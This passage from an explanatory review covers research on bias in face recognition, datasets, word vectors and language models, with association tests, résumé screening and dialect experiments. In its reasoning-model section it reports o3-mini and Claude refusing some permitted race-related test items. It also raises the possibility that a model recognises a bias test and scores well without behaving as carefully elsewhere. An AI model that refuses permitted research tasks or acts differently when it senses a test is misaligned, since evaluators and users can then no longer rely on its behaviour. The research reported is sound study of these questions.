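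The effect also occurs in deep networks, which have many layers. Wang, Sliwinska and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct patterns of neural response to faces from different races*, tested VGG-Face, a network trained on about 2.6 million photographs of some 2,600 people. The task was to tell whether two photographs showed the same man, with 90 pairs each of Asian, Black and White faces. The network performed better on the White faces. Wang and colleagues attribute such biases to the training images. They cite Tian and colleagues (2021), who reversed the bias in a deep network by training it on non-White faces, much as O'Toole and colleagues had exchanged the races thirty years earlier.

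### Audits of finished face recognition programs

Experiments like these prove that the mix of training images can cause a race effect, but they don't measure how large the effect is in the programs that police forces and border agencies buy. To measure that, researchers have to do an audit, in which they test finished programs that other people built.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs large tests of this kind. *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips, Jiang and colleagues, 2011) used entries from NIST's 2006 competition. The study combined the scores of eight programs from France, Germany and the United States into one "Western" score, and those of five programs from China, Japan and Korea into one "East Asian" score. Each program rated how similar the faces were in two photographs, one taken under controlled lighting and the other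 in uncontrolled light, such as in a corridor. The test had 205,114 pairs of East Asian faces and 3,359,404 pairs of Caucasian faces.

The researchers looked mainly at the strict settings that security systems usually need, at which a program rarely accepts two different people as the same person. At these settings, the Western programs were more accurate on Caucasian faces and the East Asian programs were more accurate on East Asian faces. Both groups of programs processed the same photographs, so differences in photo quality cannot explain why the advantage reversed.

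In a smaller test, Phillips and colleagues used 40 pairs of each race, matched for age and sex, and measured accuracy across all settings. This time both groups of programs did better on Caucasian faces, but the gap was far larger for the Western programs. The race with the higher overall accuracy therefore depended on the test, but in both tests the programs' relative accuracy on the two races was linked to their origin. The researchers also tested 26 students on these pairs, and the students' accuracy varied less with the race of the faces than the programs' did.

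Phillips and colleagues could not confirm the obvious explanation, that the two groups of programs had learned from different faces, because the developers had submitted their programs without the source code or the training images. It is also impossible to tell how many of the programs were neural networks. Phillips and colleagues thought that all the developers had probably used an earlier NIST collection, which was 70% Caucasian and 22% East Asian, and that the East Asian developers might have added more East Asian faces of their own, but they called this explanation tentative. The two groups of programs could also have differed in other ways, such as how they corrected for lighting. O'Toole and colleagues could rule out such differences because they had changed only the mix of faces.

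The best-known audit is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested three companies' sex-classification programs on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) point out in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* that many people have since cited such results as evidence about face recognition, which is a different task. Sex classification sorts one photograph into a category, while face recognition compares two photographs to see whether they show the same person.

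Grother and colleagues tested 189 face recognition programs from 99 developers for NIST, using 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. By then, such programs typically used a neural network to turn each face into a list of numbers for comparison. The researchers counted false positives, in which a program matches photographs of two different people, and false negatives, in which it fails to match two photographs of the same person. A false positive can let an impostor unlock a phone or lead to a false accusation. After a false negative, the person often just has to try again.

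False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. On good-quality photographs from immigration applications, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. They were also higher for women than for men. But a number of programs developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which is further evidence, though not proof, that training data contributes to the differences. Large differences are not inevitable, since Grother and colleagues could detect no differences in the false positive rates of some very accurate programs for searching a database of faces.

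False negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. White and African American people had the lowest rates in police mugshots, but in lower-quality photographs from border crossings, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others. Grother and colleagues attributed the contrast to image quality, because police photographers follow a standard set-up designed to suit all races and border officers often cannot. A camera that underexposes dark skin could cause such errors even in a network trained on a perfectly balanced set of faces, so people can misjudge the cause of the errors an audit finds.

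According to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, the agency's 2022 follow-up showed that the differences had shrunk, but it was difficult to measure by how much, partly because the answer depends on which groups and statistics one compares. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, with tables last updated in March 2025, divides people into 50 groups by region of birth, age and sex. It sets each program's threshold to produce 3 false matches per 100,000 pairs of different people overall, then compares the groups with the most and fewest false matches. A program could meet the overall target while wrongly matching 30 pairs per 100,000 in one group and 0.3 in another, a ratio of 100. NIST lists too few training images of a group as a possible cause of false positives, but a test of finished programs can't confirm the cause.

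### Telling datasets apart

A collection of photographs can be skewed in ways other than race. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) devised a test for skew that does not require knowing in advance what the skew is. They trained a program to guess which of 12 well-known research datasets an image came from. If all the datasets represented the visual world fairly, the task should be very hard.

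Their program was a linear support vector machine, which is not a neural network. After training on 1,000 images from each dataset, it correctly identified the source of new images 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Some of the datasets had different purposes, so the researchers repeated the test using only cars cropped from the images in five datasets. The program still scored 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. One dataset had more side views, and another had more racing cars.

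Torralba and Efros trained programs to find images containing cars and scored their precision. The average score was 53.4% when the test images came from the same dataset as the training images, and 27.5% when they came from other datasets.

Over the next decade, researchers built much larger and more varied collections. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the guessing game with neural networks and three of these collections. YFCC contains photographs from Flickr, while CC and DataComp contain images from across the web. After training on a million images from each collection, a modern network identified which collection a new image came from 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Twenty machine learning researchers, who could look through as many labelled examples as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

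The task did not need a powerful network. AlexNet, a design from 2012, scored 77.8%, and a network with only 7,000 weights scored 72.4%. Liu and He also split a single collection at random into three artificial datasets. Networks could memorise a limited number of the training images, but they did no better than guessing on new ones. The high scores on the original collections therefore came from real differences between them.

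Liu and He believed that networks were relying at least partly on the content of the images, because accuracy stayed high after they blurred the images or added noise. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, showed that much of the accuracy came from traces of the images' original sizes. The collections contain images of different sizes, and resizing them all to one standard size leaves faint traces. Networks can use these traces as a shortcut like the one in the tank story, but this shortcut is well documented. Saleknia and Sabokrou gave three trained networks 1,000 meaningless computer-generated textures at 100 × 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, and each network assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp. When they disrupted the traces by resizing the real images twice, accuracy fell from about 85% to about 70%.

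How much the collections differ in content is less clear. Saleknia and Sabokrou sorted the images into three clusters using another network, which had learned without labels to place images with similar content close together. Because the clusters matched the three collections only 47% of the time, Saleknia and Sabokrou concluded that the collections differ little in content. But clustering picks out the largest differences among images, such as whether they show animals or landscapes, and can miss smaller differences that are consistent across a collection. A simple classifier trained on the same network's features identified the correct collection 67% of the time. Some of that accuracy may still come from traces of image size, so the contribution of content probably lies between the two figures.

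Telling two datasets apart shows that they cannot both be representative, but not which one is skewed or whether the skew is unfair to anyone. Liu and He give the example of a dataset of indoor furniture, which would be a very poor sample of the world but mostly free of social bias.

### The same test on the training text of language models

Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, applied the guessing game to web text collections used for pretraining. They examined seven open collections, all filtered from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Three of these, C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb, had gone through similar cleaning, yet a small language model identified which one a passage came from 74.8% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. Between C4 and FineWeb alone, the model scored about 88%, while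 two machine learning researchers averaged 63%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Much of the difference between C4 and FineWeb was in text layout. Removing line breaks, list markers and similar formatting lowered the model's accuracy to 72%. When a different language model paraphrased every passage instead, accuracy fell only to about 80%, or to 66% when the instructions also discouraged formatting. The collections therefore also differed in vocabulary and subject matter, although they came from the same archive.

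As with the car pictures, a model trained on one collection did worse on others. Mansour and Heckel measured this with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. A model trained on C4 had a perplexity of 30.5 on new text from C4 but 54.8 on text from DCLM-Baseline, another collection. A model trained on the same total amount of text, drawn equally from all seven collections, scored 32.8 on C4 and 33.4 on DCLM-Baseline, so mixing the sources removed most of the gap but made the model slightly worse on C4.

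Language models also reproduce the quirks of the collections they are trained on. Mansour and Heckel generated text with models trained on these collections, and a classifier trained only on the original collections could identify which one each model had learned from. For a model trained on several sources, the same method estimated the proportion of each in the training data. Mansour and Heckel first called these traces "bias" but changed the term to "fingerprints" so that readers would not mistake them for prejudice about race or gender.

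## Association tests, from word vectors to reasoning models

Language models learn vocabulary and layout from their training text, and they could learn its stereotypes in the same way. Researchers often check for this with association tests, which measure how strongly a model links a group with an attribute without asking it for an opinion. They have used much the same word lists to test word vectors in the 2010s and reasoning models in 2025, so these tests are the most direct way to track one kind of bias across generations of models.

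### The human test and what it measures

Most of the word lists come from the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which the psychologist Anthony Greenwald and two colleagues introduced in 1998. A person sorts words on a screen as fast as possible, using two keys. In one round, flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects share the other with unpleasant words. Another round switches the pairings. Most people are slower when flowers share a key with unpleasant words, and psychologists use the delay to measure how closely a person associates flowers with pleasantness. In the race version, people are often faster when white faces or names share a key with pleasant words, even if they sincerely support equality.

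Psychologists disagree about what the delay means. Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, points out that the test's promoters once said it revealed a part of the mind that questions cannot reach, but now say only that it measures the strength of associations. Schimmack argues that the IAT is a noisy measure of the same attitudes people report in questionnaires. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, favour another account, in which people automatically learn which things tend to occur together around them, whatever they believe. If that is right, a program that learns only from which words occur together should form similar associations.

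### The word-vector test

In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) looked for such associations in word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, learned from the words that occur near it. Their main vectors had 300 numbers each and were trained with a program called GloVe on 840 billion tokens of web text. GloVe fits its vectors to counts of neighbouring words and is not usually classed as a neural network, but the results were similar with word2vec, which is a small neural network.

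The test measures the similarity of two words by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Let A be a set of pleasant words and B a set of unpleasant ones. The association of a word w is

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

To compare flowers (X) with insects (Y), the researchers calculated an effect size:

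d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all the words in X and Y

Suppose that vectors have only two numbers, "pleasant" is (1, 0) and "unpleasant" is (0, 1). Four other words might then score as follows:

| Word | Vector | Cosine with "pleasant" | Cosine with "unpleasant" | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rose | (4, 3) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| tulip | (4, −3) | 0.8 | −0.6 | 1.4 |
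| wasp | (3, 4) | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| ant | (−3, 4) | −0.6 | 0.8 | −1.4 |

The flowers average 0.8 and the insects −0.8, a difference of 1.6. The standard deviation of the four scores is 1, so the effect size is also 1.6. To check whether a result could be due to chance, the researchers calculated the probability that a random division of the same words into two groups would give a larger difference. For the flowers and insects in the actual study, this probability was less than one in ten million.

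Caliskan and colleagues chose eight IAT findings about widespread attitudes for which word lists were available, and the word vectors reproduced all eight.

| Groups compared | Attributes | Effect size in people | Effect size in word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American names, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
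| Male names, female names | Career, family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics, arts | Male, female | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science, arts | Male, female | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Mental illness, physical illness | Temporary, permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 |
| Young people's names, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

The two columns show associations in the same direction, but their sizes cannot be compared because one is based on variation in people's response times and the other on variation among words. The word vectors also reproduced the race result with names from an experiment in which employers offered more interviews to applicants with European American names than to those with identical CVs but African American names.

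*Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) used longer word lists and again found European American names closer to pleasant words than African American names. But it found no clear difference in pleasantness between male and female names. The gender stereotypes in word vectors were therefore about roles, such as career and family, rather than pleasantness.

Some of the associations also matched employment figures. For 50 occupations, Caliskan and colleagues compared the word vector's association with female words to the percentage of American workers in that job who were women in 2015. The correlation was 0.90, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. For first names that both sexes use, the correlation between the name's association with female words and the percentage of people with that name who were women in the 1990 census was 0.84. The training that produced the racial association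 therefore also produced associations that reflect facts about the labour market, and nothing in the vectors distinguishes one from the other.

### Sentence encoders and early language models

Around 2018, neural networks such as BERT began to give a word a different vector in every sentence, as *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings* (2023) explains. Association tests on these networks therefore have to put words into sentences. In 2019 Chandler May and colleagues used simple sentences such as "This is Katie" and compared the vectors of the whole sentences. Only some of the familiar associations appeared, and the results varied in ways that made May and colleagues doubt whether cosine similarity was a suitable measure. A team led by Keita Kurita instead measured the probability BERT assigned to different words for a blank in a sentence, and got more consistent results.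 These scores still depended on the sentences the researchers chose, so a missing association could mean either that the network had not learned it or that the sentences did not elicit it.

### Chatbots that pass direct tests of bias

By the early 2020s, developers were training chatbots to avoid prejudiced answers, and many companies no longer gave outsiders access to their models' vectors. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore designed a test that needs only a model's written answers. They first gave GPT-4 three standard tests of overt bias, and it did well. For example, it correctly identified 98% of the questions that did not contain enough information to answer.

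In the new test, the prompt gives two names or group labels, such as Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of words. The model has to write one of the two names after each word. For groups a and b, the score is

bias = N(a, A)/N(a) + N(b, B)/N(b) − 1

Here N(a) is the number of words the model assigns to group a, and N(a, A) is how many of those words fit the stereotype of group a. The terms for b work the same way. A score of 1 means that every choice fits the stereotypes, −1 means that every choice goes against them, and 0 means that the choices have no overall lean.

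In one response, GPT-4 divided 14 school subjects equally between "girl" and "boy". Five of the girl's seven subjects were humanities or arts and five of the boy's seven were sciences, so the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another, it gave all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black", for a score of 1.

Bai and colleagues used 33,600 prompts on 21 stereotypes to test two GPT models, two Claude 3 models and four models based on Llama. They found consistent biases on 19 of the 21, although the sexual orientation bias favoured gay people. The average score was about 0.42 standard deviations above zero, judging by the published statistics. Larger models tended to show stronger associations than smaller ones.

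A second test measured bias in models' decisions. For example, a model wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then recommended which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which one on management. Decisions also went against marginalised groups more often than chance, but the effect was about half as large, at 0.22 standard deviations.

To study how associations relate to decisions, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 complete a word association test and make a decision in the same prompt. Each one-point increase in the association score went with a 2.68-fold increase in the odds of a discriminatory decision. If the chance of such a decision were 50% at a score of 0, it would be about 73% at a score of 1.

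This is good evidence that the associations and decisions go together, but weaker evidence that the associations cause the decisions. GPT-4 had already written its word pairs when it made the decision, and it may have stayed consistent with them. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the decisions also closely resembled the word lists. GPT-4 discriminated less when they asked about one person at a time instead of a pair. It approved of female students studying science 91% of the time, compared with 100% for the humanities.

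The prompt may also encourage stereotypes. *Could you be wrong* (2025) describes giving ChatGPT one of these prompts and then asking whether it could be wrong. ChatGPT's reply identified the bias in its word pairs and indicated that it had interpreted the prompt as a request for stereotypical answers. This is only one conversation, and a model's account of its own behaviour is not reliable. But the explanation is plausible, because a list of words such as "wedding" and "office" beside two names gives a model little basis other than stereotypes for pairing them.

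### Reasoning effort as a counterpart of response time

Bai's test records which word a model chooses, while the human IAT records how long a person takes to respond. In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) used a closer counterpart to response time by counting the tokens in the intermediate steps that reasoning models write before they answer.

Each prompt listed the words for two groups and two categories, then gave a rule, such as always categorising men under "career" and women under "family". The model had to categorise one name, such as Steve. In the other condition the rule was reversed, so Steve belonged under "family". Both versions are equally simple, with an obvious right answer, so a model with no relevant associations should need about the same amount of reasoning for each. In an illustration from Lee and Lai, the model uses 64 tokens when the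 rule fits the stereotype and 192 when it does not.

Lee and Lai ran Caliskan and colleagues' ten comparisons and restored some rare words that the word-vector test had left out. They tested five models, varying the wording of the request in 20 ways. The table shows the number of comparisons in which each model used significantly more or less reasoning when the rule went against the usual association.

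| Model | More reasoning | No significant difference | Less reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | 0 | 7 |

Of the models for which Lee and Lai summarise effect sizes, o3-mini showed the largest effects. It used 53% more reasoning tokens on average when the rule went against the usual association. Its significant effect sizes ranged from 0.53 to 1.26, compared with 0.12 to 0.72 for DeepSeek-R1.

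Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the usual pattern for flowers and insects, for instruments and weapons, and for young and old people. But in all the comparisons about race and gender, and in the one about illness, it used more reasoning tokens when the rule fitted the usual association. Lee and Lai think its safety training is the likely reason. Claude discussed whether the task involved bias in 88% of its reasoning, compared with less than 4% for the other models whose reasoning they could read. It also mentioned the IAT by name in about 16% of the responses they analysed. These discussions did not account for the extra reasoning, because Claude mentioned the IAT more often when the rule went against the stereotype, and it used fewer tokens in those cases.

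o3-mini and Claude sometimes refused the task, almost always when it concerned race. About 85% of o3-mini's refusals came when the rule went against the stereotype, while 84% of Claude's came when the rule agreed with it. Lee and Lai left refusals out of their main results because they were unusually long and would have distorted the token counts.

Extra reasoning is not necessarily a sign of prejudice. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models form an early guess and tend to reflect excessively when later steps conflict with it. A rule that puts Steve under "family" or pairs flowers with unpleasant words could create such a conflict. The token counts are good evidence that the associations exist and affect how a model works through a task, but they do not show that the model would treat Steve unfairly.

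### Different results from newer models

Reasoning can also weaken the associations in a model's answers. Apsel and Jones gave Bai's word test to newer models with and without reasoning, using 15 stereotypes that had produced consistent bias before. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.59 to 0.18. The score for OpenAI's models fell from 0.41 (GPT-4.1) to 0.13 (o3), but because these are different models, reasoning may not be the only cause. Scores hardly changed for Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.52 and 0.49) or Llama 3.3 (0.46 in both).

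Apsel and Jones then tried words that have no connection with social groups. The word "cause" is neutral but often appears near words such as "damage", while "restore" often appears near words such as "peace". The models tended to pair words like "cause" with unpleasant terms and words like "restore" with pleasant ones, and reasoning made no significant difference. Reasoning therefore does not weaken learned associations in general. Apsel and Jones suggest that it gives some models a chance to apply what developers taught them about social stereotypes. A model might also recognise the test, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet often did, and a low score would then not guarantee that it behaves as carefully elsewhere.

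Reasoning does not always reduce bias. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, tested ten models in a medical setting and found biased associations in all of them, with an average score of 0.61 for race. Step-by-step reasoning did not significantly reduce the bias.

In *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, Cohen and Kincaid (2026) used another test and found almost no bias in one model. They gave models a word such as "salary" and two pairs to choose from. In one condition the pairs were "male and career" and "female and family", and in the other the genders were switched. For "salary", the right choice was always the pair containing "career". The researchers counted refusals separately so that they would not be mistaken for errors caused by a stereotype.

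For gender and career, Claude Sonnet 4 was 8.6 percentage points less accurate when the pairs went against the stereotype. The gap was 1.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 points for GPT-5, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Each condition had only 80 words per topic, so the estimate for Claude is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 3 to 17 points.

GPT-5's result is compatible with the high scores on Bai's test, because stereotypes can affect the answer more easily on Bai's test. Every word in Cohen and Kincaid's test has a right answer, which a capable model can find even if it has learned the stereotype, whereas Bai's test has no right answer, so a weak association can decide the choice. For the same reason, comparing a cosine, a word choice and a token count cannot show whether bias has grown or shrunk since 2017. The tests show that many of the associations in word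 vectors reappeared in language models made years later, though the newest results vary too much between models for the associations to be inevitable.

### Prejudice, facts and the choice of words

An association with a group can have causes other than prejudice. The occupational associations Caliskan and colleagues found match employment figures closely, so much of the pattern probably reflects who does which job. Such associations can still cause harm. If 90% of a country's nurses are women, a program that assumes every nurse is a woman will be right nine times out of ten but wrong about every male nurse. Employment figures also cannot explain why word vectors place European American names closer to words such as "pleasant".

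Word frequency could explain part of that result. Vectors for rare names are less reliable because the program has few examples to learn from. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier findings that scores on the word-vector test depend on how often the words occur and which words the researchers choose. Caliskan and colleagues dropped several African American names that were too rare in the training text. They removed the same number of European American names to keep the lists the same length, but this did not ensure that the remaining names were equally common.

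Word frequency is a less likely explanation for GPT-4's answers about "black" and "white", because both words are very common. But they also have meanings unrelated to people, and English often uses darkness as a metaphor for something bad. Apsel and Jones suspect a similar problem with "dark" and "light" as words for skin tone, and with "fat" and "thin", for which reasoning had little effect on the scores. Names have less of this problem, and Bai and colleagues found weaker bias with African and Arab names than with the word "black". Tests that use colour words therefore probably overstate racial bias, but the results for names suggest that metaphor does not fully explain it.

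Even when the association is about people, calling it "implicit" can be misleading. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) argues that the word-vector test measures explicit and implicit bias together. A corpus contains openly racist statements as well as word pairings that nobody intended, and both affect the same vector. The distinction matters less for a language model than for a person, because training on either kind of text can produce the same association.

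### Whether associations predict harmful decisions

The harder objection is that an association may not affect anything a model does for its users. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested this by training word vectors with word2vec and a similar program, fastText. They then made the vectors more or less biased, either by changing the training sentences or by adjusting the finished vectors. Each time, they built the vectors into a neural network that did a practical task and checked whether the network's treatment of different groups also changed.

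One task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", "she" is the farmer, but a biased program may choose the nurse. The other was to detect hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. Across hundreds of trained networks, the association score and the bias in the task were moderately to strongly correlated in only a handful of conditions. In most, the correlation was absent or negative. A developer who reduced the association score could therefore wrongly believe that a product had become fairer.

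Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, replied that the two measurements had usually covered different biases. For example, a test of whether women are linked with family may be of little use in predicting how a program handles insults. Katô and Miyao took characteristic words from the data for each practical task and used them in the association test. The two measurements then had a moderate to high correlation for some tasks but little or none for others, so the mismatch explains only part of the earlier failure.

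Association tests on people can also be poor predictors of behaviour. Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018), in *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior*, combined 217 research reports covering 36,071 participants. The average correlation was 0.37 in studies with the most suitable methods, including a close match between the IAT and the behaviour, and 0.02 in studies with the least suitable methods. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* compared IAT scores with 250 outcomes. The average correlation was only 0.079, so the scores accounted for less than 1% of the variation.

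Defenders of the IAT answer that even modest correlations can have serious consequences when they affect many people at once or the same person repeatedly (Greenwald, 2015). This argument applies strongly to a language model that screens job applications. If an association changes one decision in a thousand, a model that makes ten million decisions will get 10,000 of them wrong because of it. But the argument assumes that the association changes decisions, which a correlation alone cannot establish.

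For language models, the evidence linking associations to decisions is strongest where both concern the same stereotype, as in Bai's work. Jia and colleagues also found that stronger associations predicted discriminatory choices in medical tasks. But the closer the match, the less researchers gain by measuring the association instead of the decision. They could give a model two job applications, or two statements in different dialects, and compare its judgments directly. Association tests are more useful as a quick first indicator of which decisions to examine, as Bai and colleagues recommend.

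## Paired-input experiments on the judgments of language models

In a paired-input test, researchers give a model two inputs that differ only in one group marker, such as a name or a dialect, and compare the outputs. If the outputs differ in the same direction over many pairs, the marker must be the cause, because nothing else changed.

### From matched résumés to language models

Social scientists first used the design on people. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published a hiring experiment in which they answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés. They randomly gave each résumé a name typical of white or black Americans. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with black-sounding names. Caliskan and colleagues later used names from this experiment in their study of word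 vectors.

Housing researchers did something similar by telephone in the late 1990s. They called landlords about advertised apartments, speaking in Standard American English, African American English or Chicano English. Across several such studies, callers who sounded black got fewer viewings and less information, often before anyone had asked about their income. In *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, Smith (2026) interviewed two computer scientists who trace their own work to these calls.

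A language model is easier to test than an employer, who would notice the same résumé arriving twice. Suppose that a model decides whether to interview 1,000 applicants. It judges every résumé once under the name Emily and once, in a fresh conversation, under the name Lakisha:

| | Interview as Lakisha | No interview as Lakisha |
|---|---|---|
| **Interview as Emily** | 250 | 50 |
| **No interview as Emily** | 20 | 680 |

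The selection rate is 30% for Emily and 27% for Lakisha. Only the 70 résumés whose outcome changed with the name contribute to the difference. With b = 50, c = 20 and n = 1,000,

difference = (b − c)/n = 0.03

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √69.1 / 1,000 ≈ 0.0083

The 95% confidence interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.4 to 4.6 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If Emily and Lakisha had each sent 1,000 different résumés, the same selection rates would give an interval from −1 to 7 points, which includes zero. Pairing removes the variation between résumés, so a paired experiment can detect much smaller effects.

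A small effect can be hard to interpret. The ratio of the two selection rates here is 0.9, while an American rule of thumb for employers treats only a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Names suggest social class and age as well as race, so the test does not isolate the effect of race.

### Résumé screening

Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington ran an early large test of this kind in 2024. According to Science News Explores' *AI job-screening tools are very prejudiced, study finds*, they matched more than 500 résumés with 500 job descriptions in nine categories, allowing over 3 million comparisons. Each of their three models turned a document into a list of numbers instead of answering questions, and a résumé ranked highly if its numbers were close to those of the job description. White-associated names had the advantage in 85.1% of the statistical tests and women's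 names in 11.1%. These are percentages of tests, not applicants, so they don't show how many people would have lost an interview.

Language models that assess résumés have often favoured women. In a 2025 study, Jiafu An and colleagues had several commercial models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models gave women higher scores than equally qualified men, but gave black men lower scores than equally qualified white men. These gaps corresponded to differences of about 1 to 3 percentage points in the chance of being hired. In another 2025 study, David Rozado gave 22 models a job description and asked them to choose between two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, then swapped the names and asked again. Across 70 professions, the models chose the candidate with the woman's name 56.9% of the time.

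The studies disagree on whether language models favour women, but they tested different kinds of model. Wilson and Caliskan's models compared documents by similarity, much as an association test compares words, while the chatbots had been trained to avoid prejudiced answers. The results therefore don't show that bias against women turned into bias in their favour between 2024 and 2025.

### Dialect

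A name is an obvious marker, and a model may have learned to be careful with it. Valentin Hofmann and three colleagues used a less obvious one in a paper in *Nature* in 2024. They adapted the matched-guise technique of the 1960s, in which listeners rate what they think are different speakers but hear one person using different accents. The models, which ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, read tweets in African American English and in Standard American English. One set of tweets consisted of pairs with the same meaning. The prompt never mentioned race. It asked for a word to describe a person who would say this, and the researchers compared the probabilities of various adjectives:

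score(x) = average over pairs of log [ P(x | African American English) / P(x | Standard American English) ]

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.2% after the first version of a tweet and 0.1% after the second, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. A positive average means the model links the adjective more strongly with African American English.

The adjectives that the models most closely linked with African American English were more negative than any stereotypes about African Americans that psychologists had recorded in people since the 1930s. When asked about black people directly, however, the newer models gave much more favourable descriptions. Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* reports that covert racism increased as overt racism declined.

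Hofmann and colleagues also asked the models to assign jobs to speakers and to judge defendants in hypothetical trials. The models gave speakers of African American English less prestigious jobs than speakers of Standard American English. They also convicted defendants who spoke African American English more often (68.7% compared with 62.1%) and sentenced them to death more often (27.7% compared with 22.8%). The only information the models had about each case was a sentence the defendant had said. Real courts do not decide cases this way, so the percentages show that dialect can affect a model's decision but do not predict actual verdicts.

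It was also unclear whether race or prestige explained the models' judgments, because African American English differs from the standard variety in both. Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University in Canada therefore added two Nigerian varieties, Nigerian Standard English and a pidgin. If a model marks down the pidgin but not Nigerian Standard English, prestige is a better explanation than race. According to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), they wrote 260 groups of sentences, each expressing the same meaning in all four varieties. Ten open-weight models judged the speaker as a possible tenant, neighbour and roommate, producing more than half a million scores for words such as "trustworthy" and "shady". The models associated the varieties with different stereotypes.

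Abdullah told Smith that ordinary tests of a model's answers will miss this bias because it lies in the probabilities of words. That is a good reason to measure probabilities, but a change in probability may not change the model's answer. If the probability of "reliable" falls from 40% to 35% and it is still the most likely word, a model that always picks the most likely word will give the same answer. Orji argues that any difference must come from the dialect, but this follows only if the four versions match in meaning and tone, which is hard to achieve in translation.

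The problem extends beyond English and beyond race. The German broadcaster DW described a study in which models portrayed speakers of German dialects as uneducated farm workers in need of anger management. Dialect can also affect the quality of the help a person receives. DW also cited research by Emma Harvey of Cornell University and her colleagues, who found that Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, gave vague or incorrect answers to questions in African American English.

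### Accents in speech

Like people, models that accept speech can react to an accent even when the words are identical. In a review of 27 hiring studies, described by the social psychologists' association SPSP, the 4,576 participants consistently preferred candidates with standard accents.

In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), researchers asked three speech models for advice in different accents. A language model then rated the helpfulness of 2,880 answers from 1 to 5, and the ratings showed no significant overall effect of accent. When the same model compared answers to two accents directly, answers to speakers with an Eastern European accent won only 31.6% of the time and lost to every other accent. Many answers had received a 3, so the ratings were probably too coarse to reveal the difference. The speech models were about equally polite to everyone, with 88% of the comparisons for respectfulness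 ending in a tie, so speakers who got slightly worse advice would not have noticed any rudeness.

The size of the effect also depends on the task. *VIBE* (2026) measured how far models' open-ended answers shifted with the speaker's accent. On recordings of 24 speakers, the average score was 8.25 when the models gave advice and 1.97 when they reviewed job candidates. These tasks also had the highest and lowest averages on a second set of recordings.

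### Blame in personal conflicts

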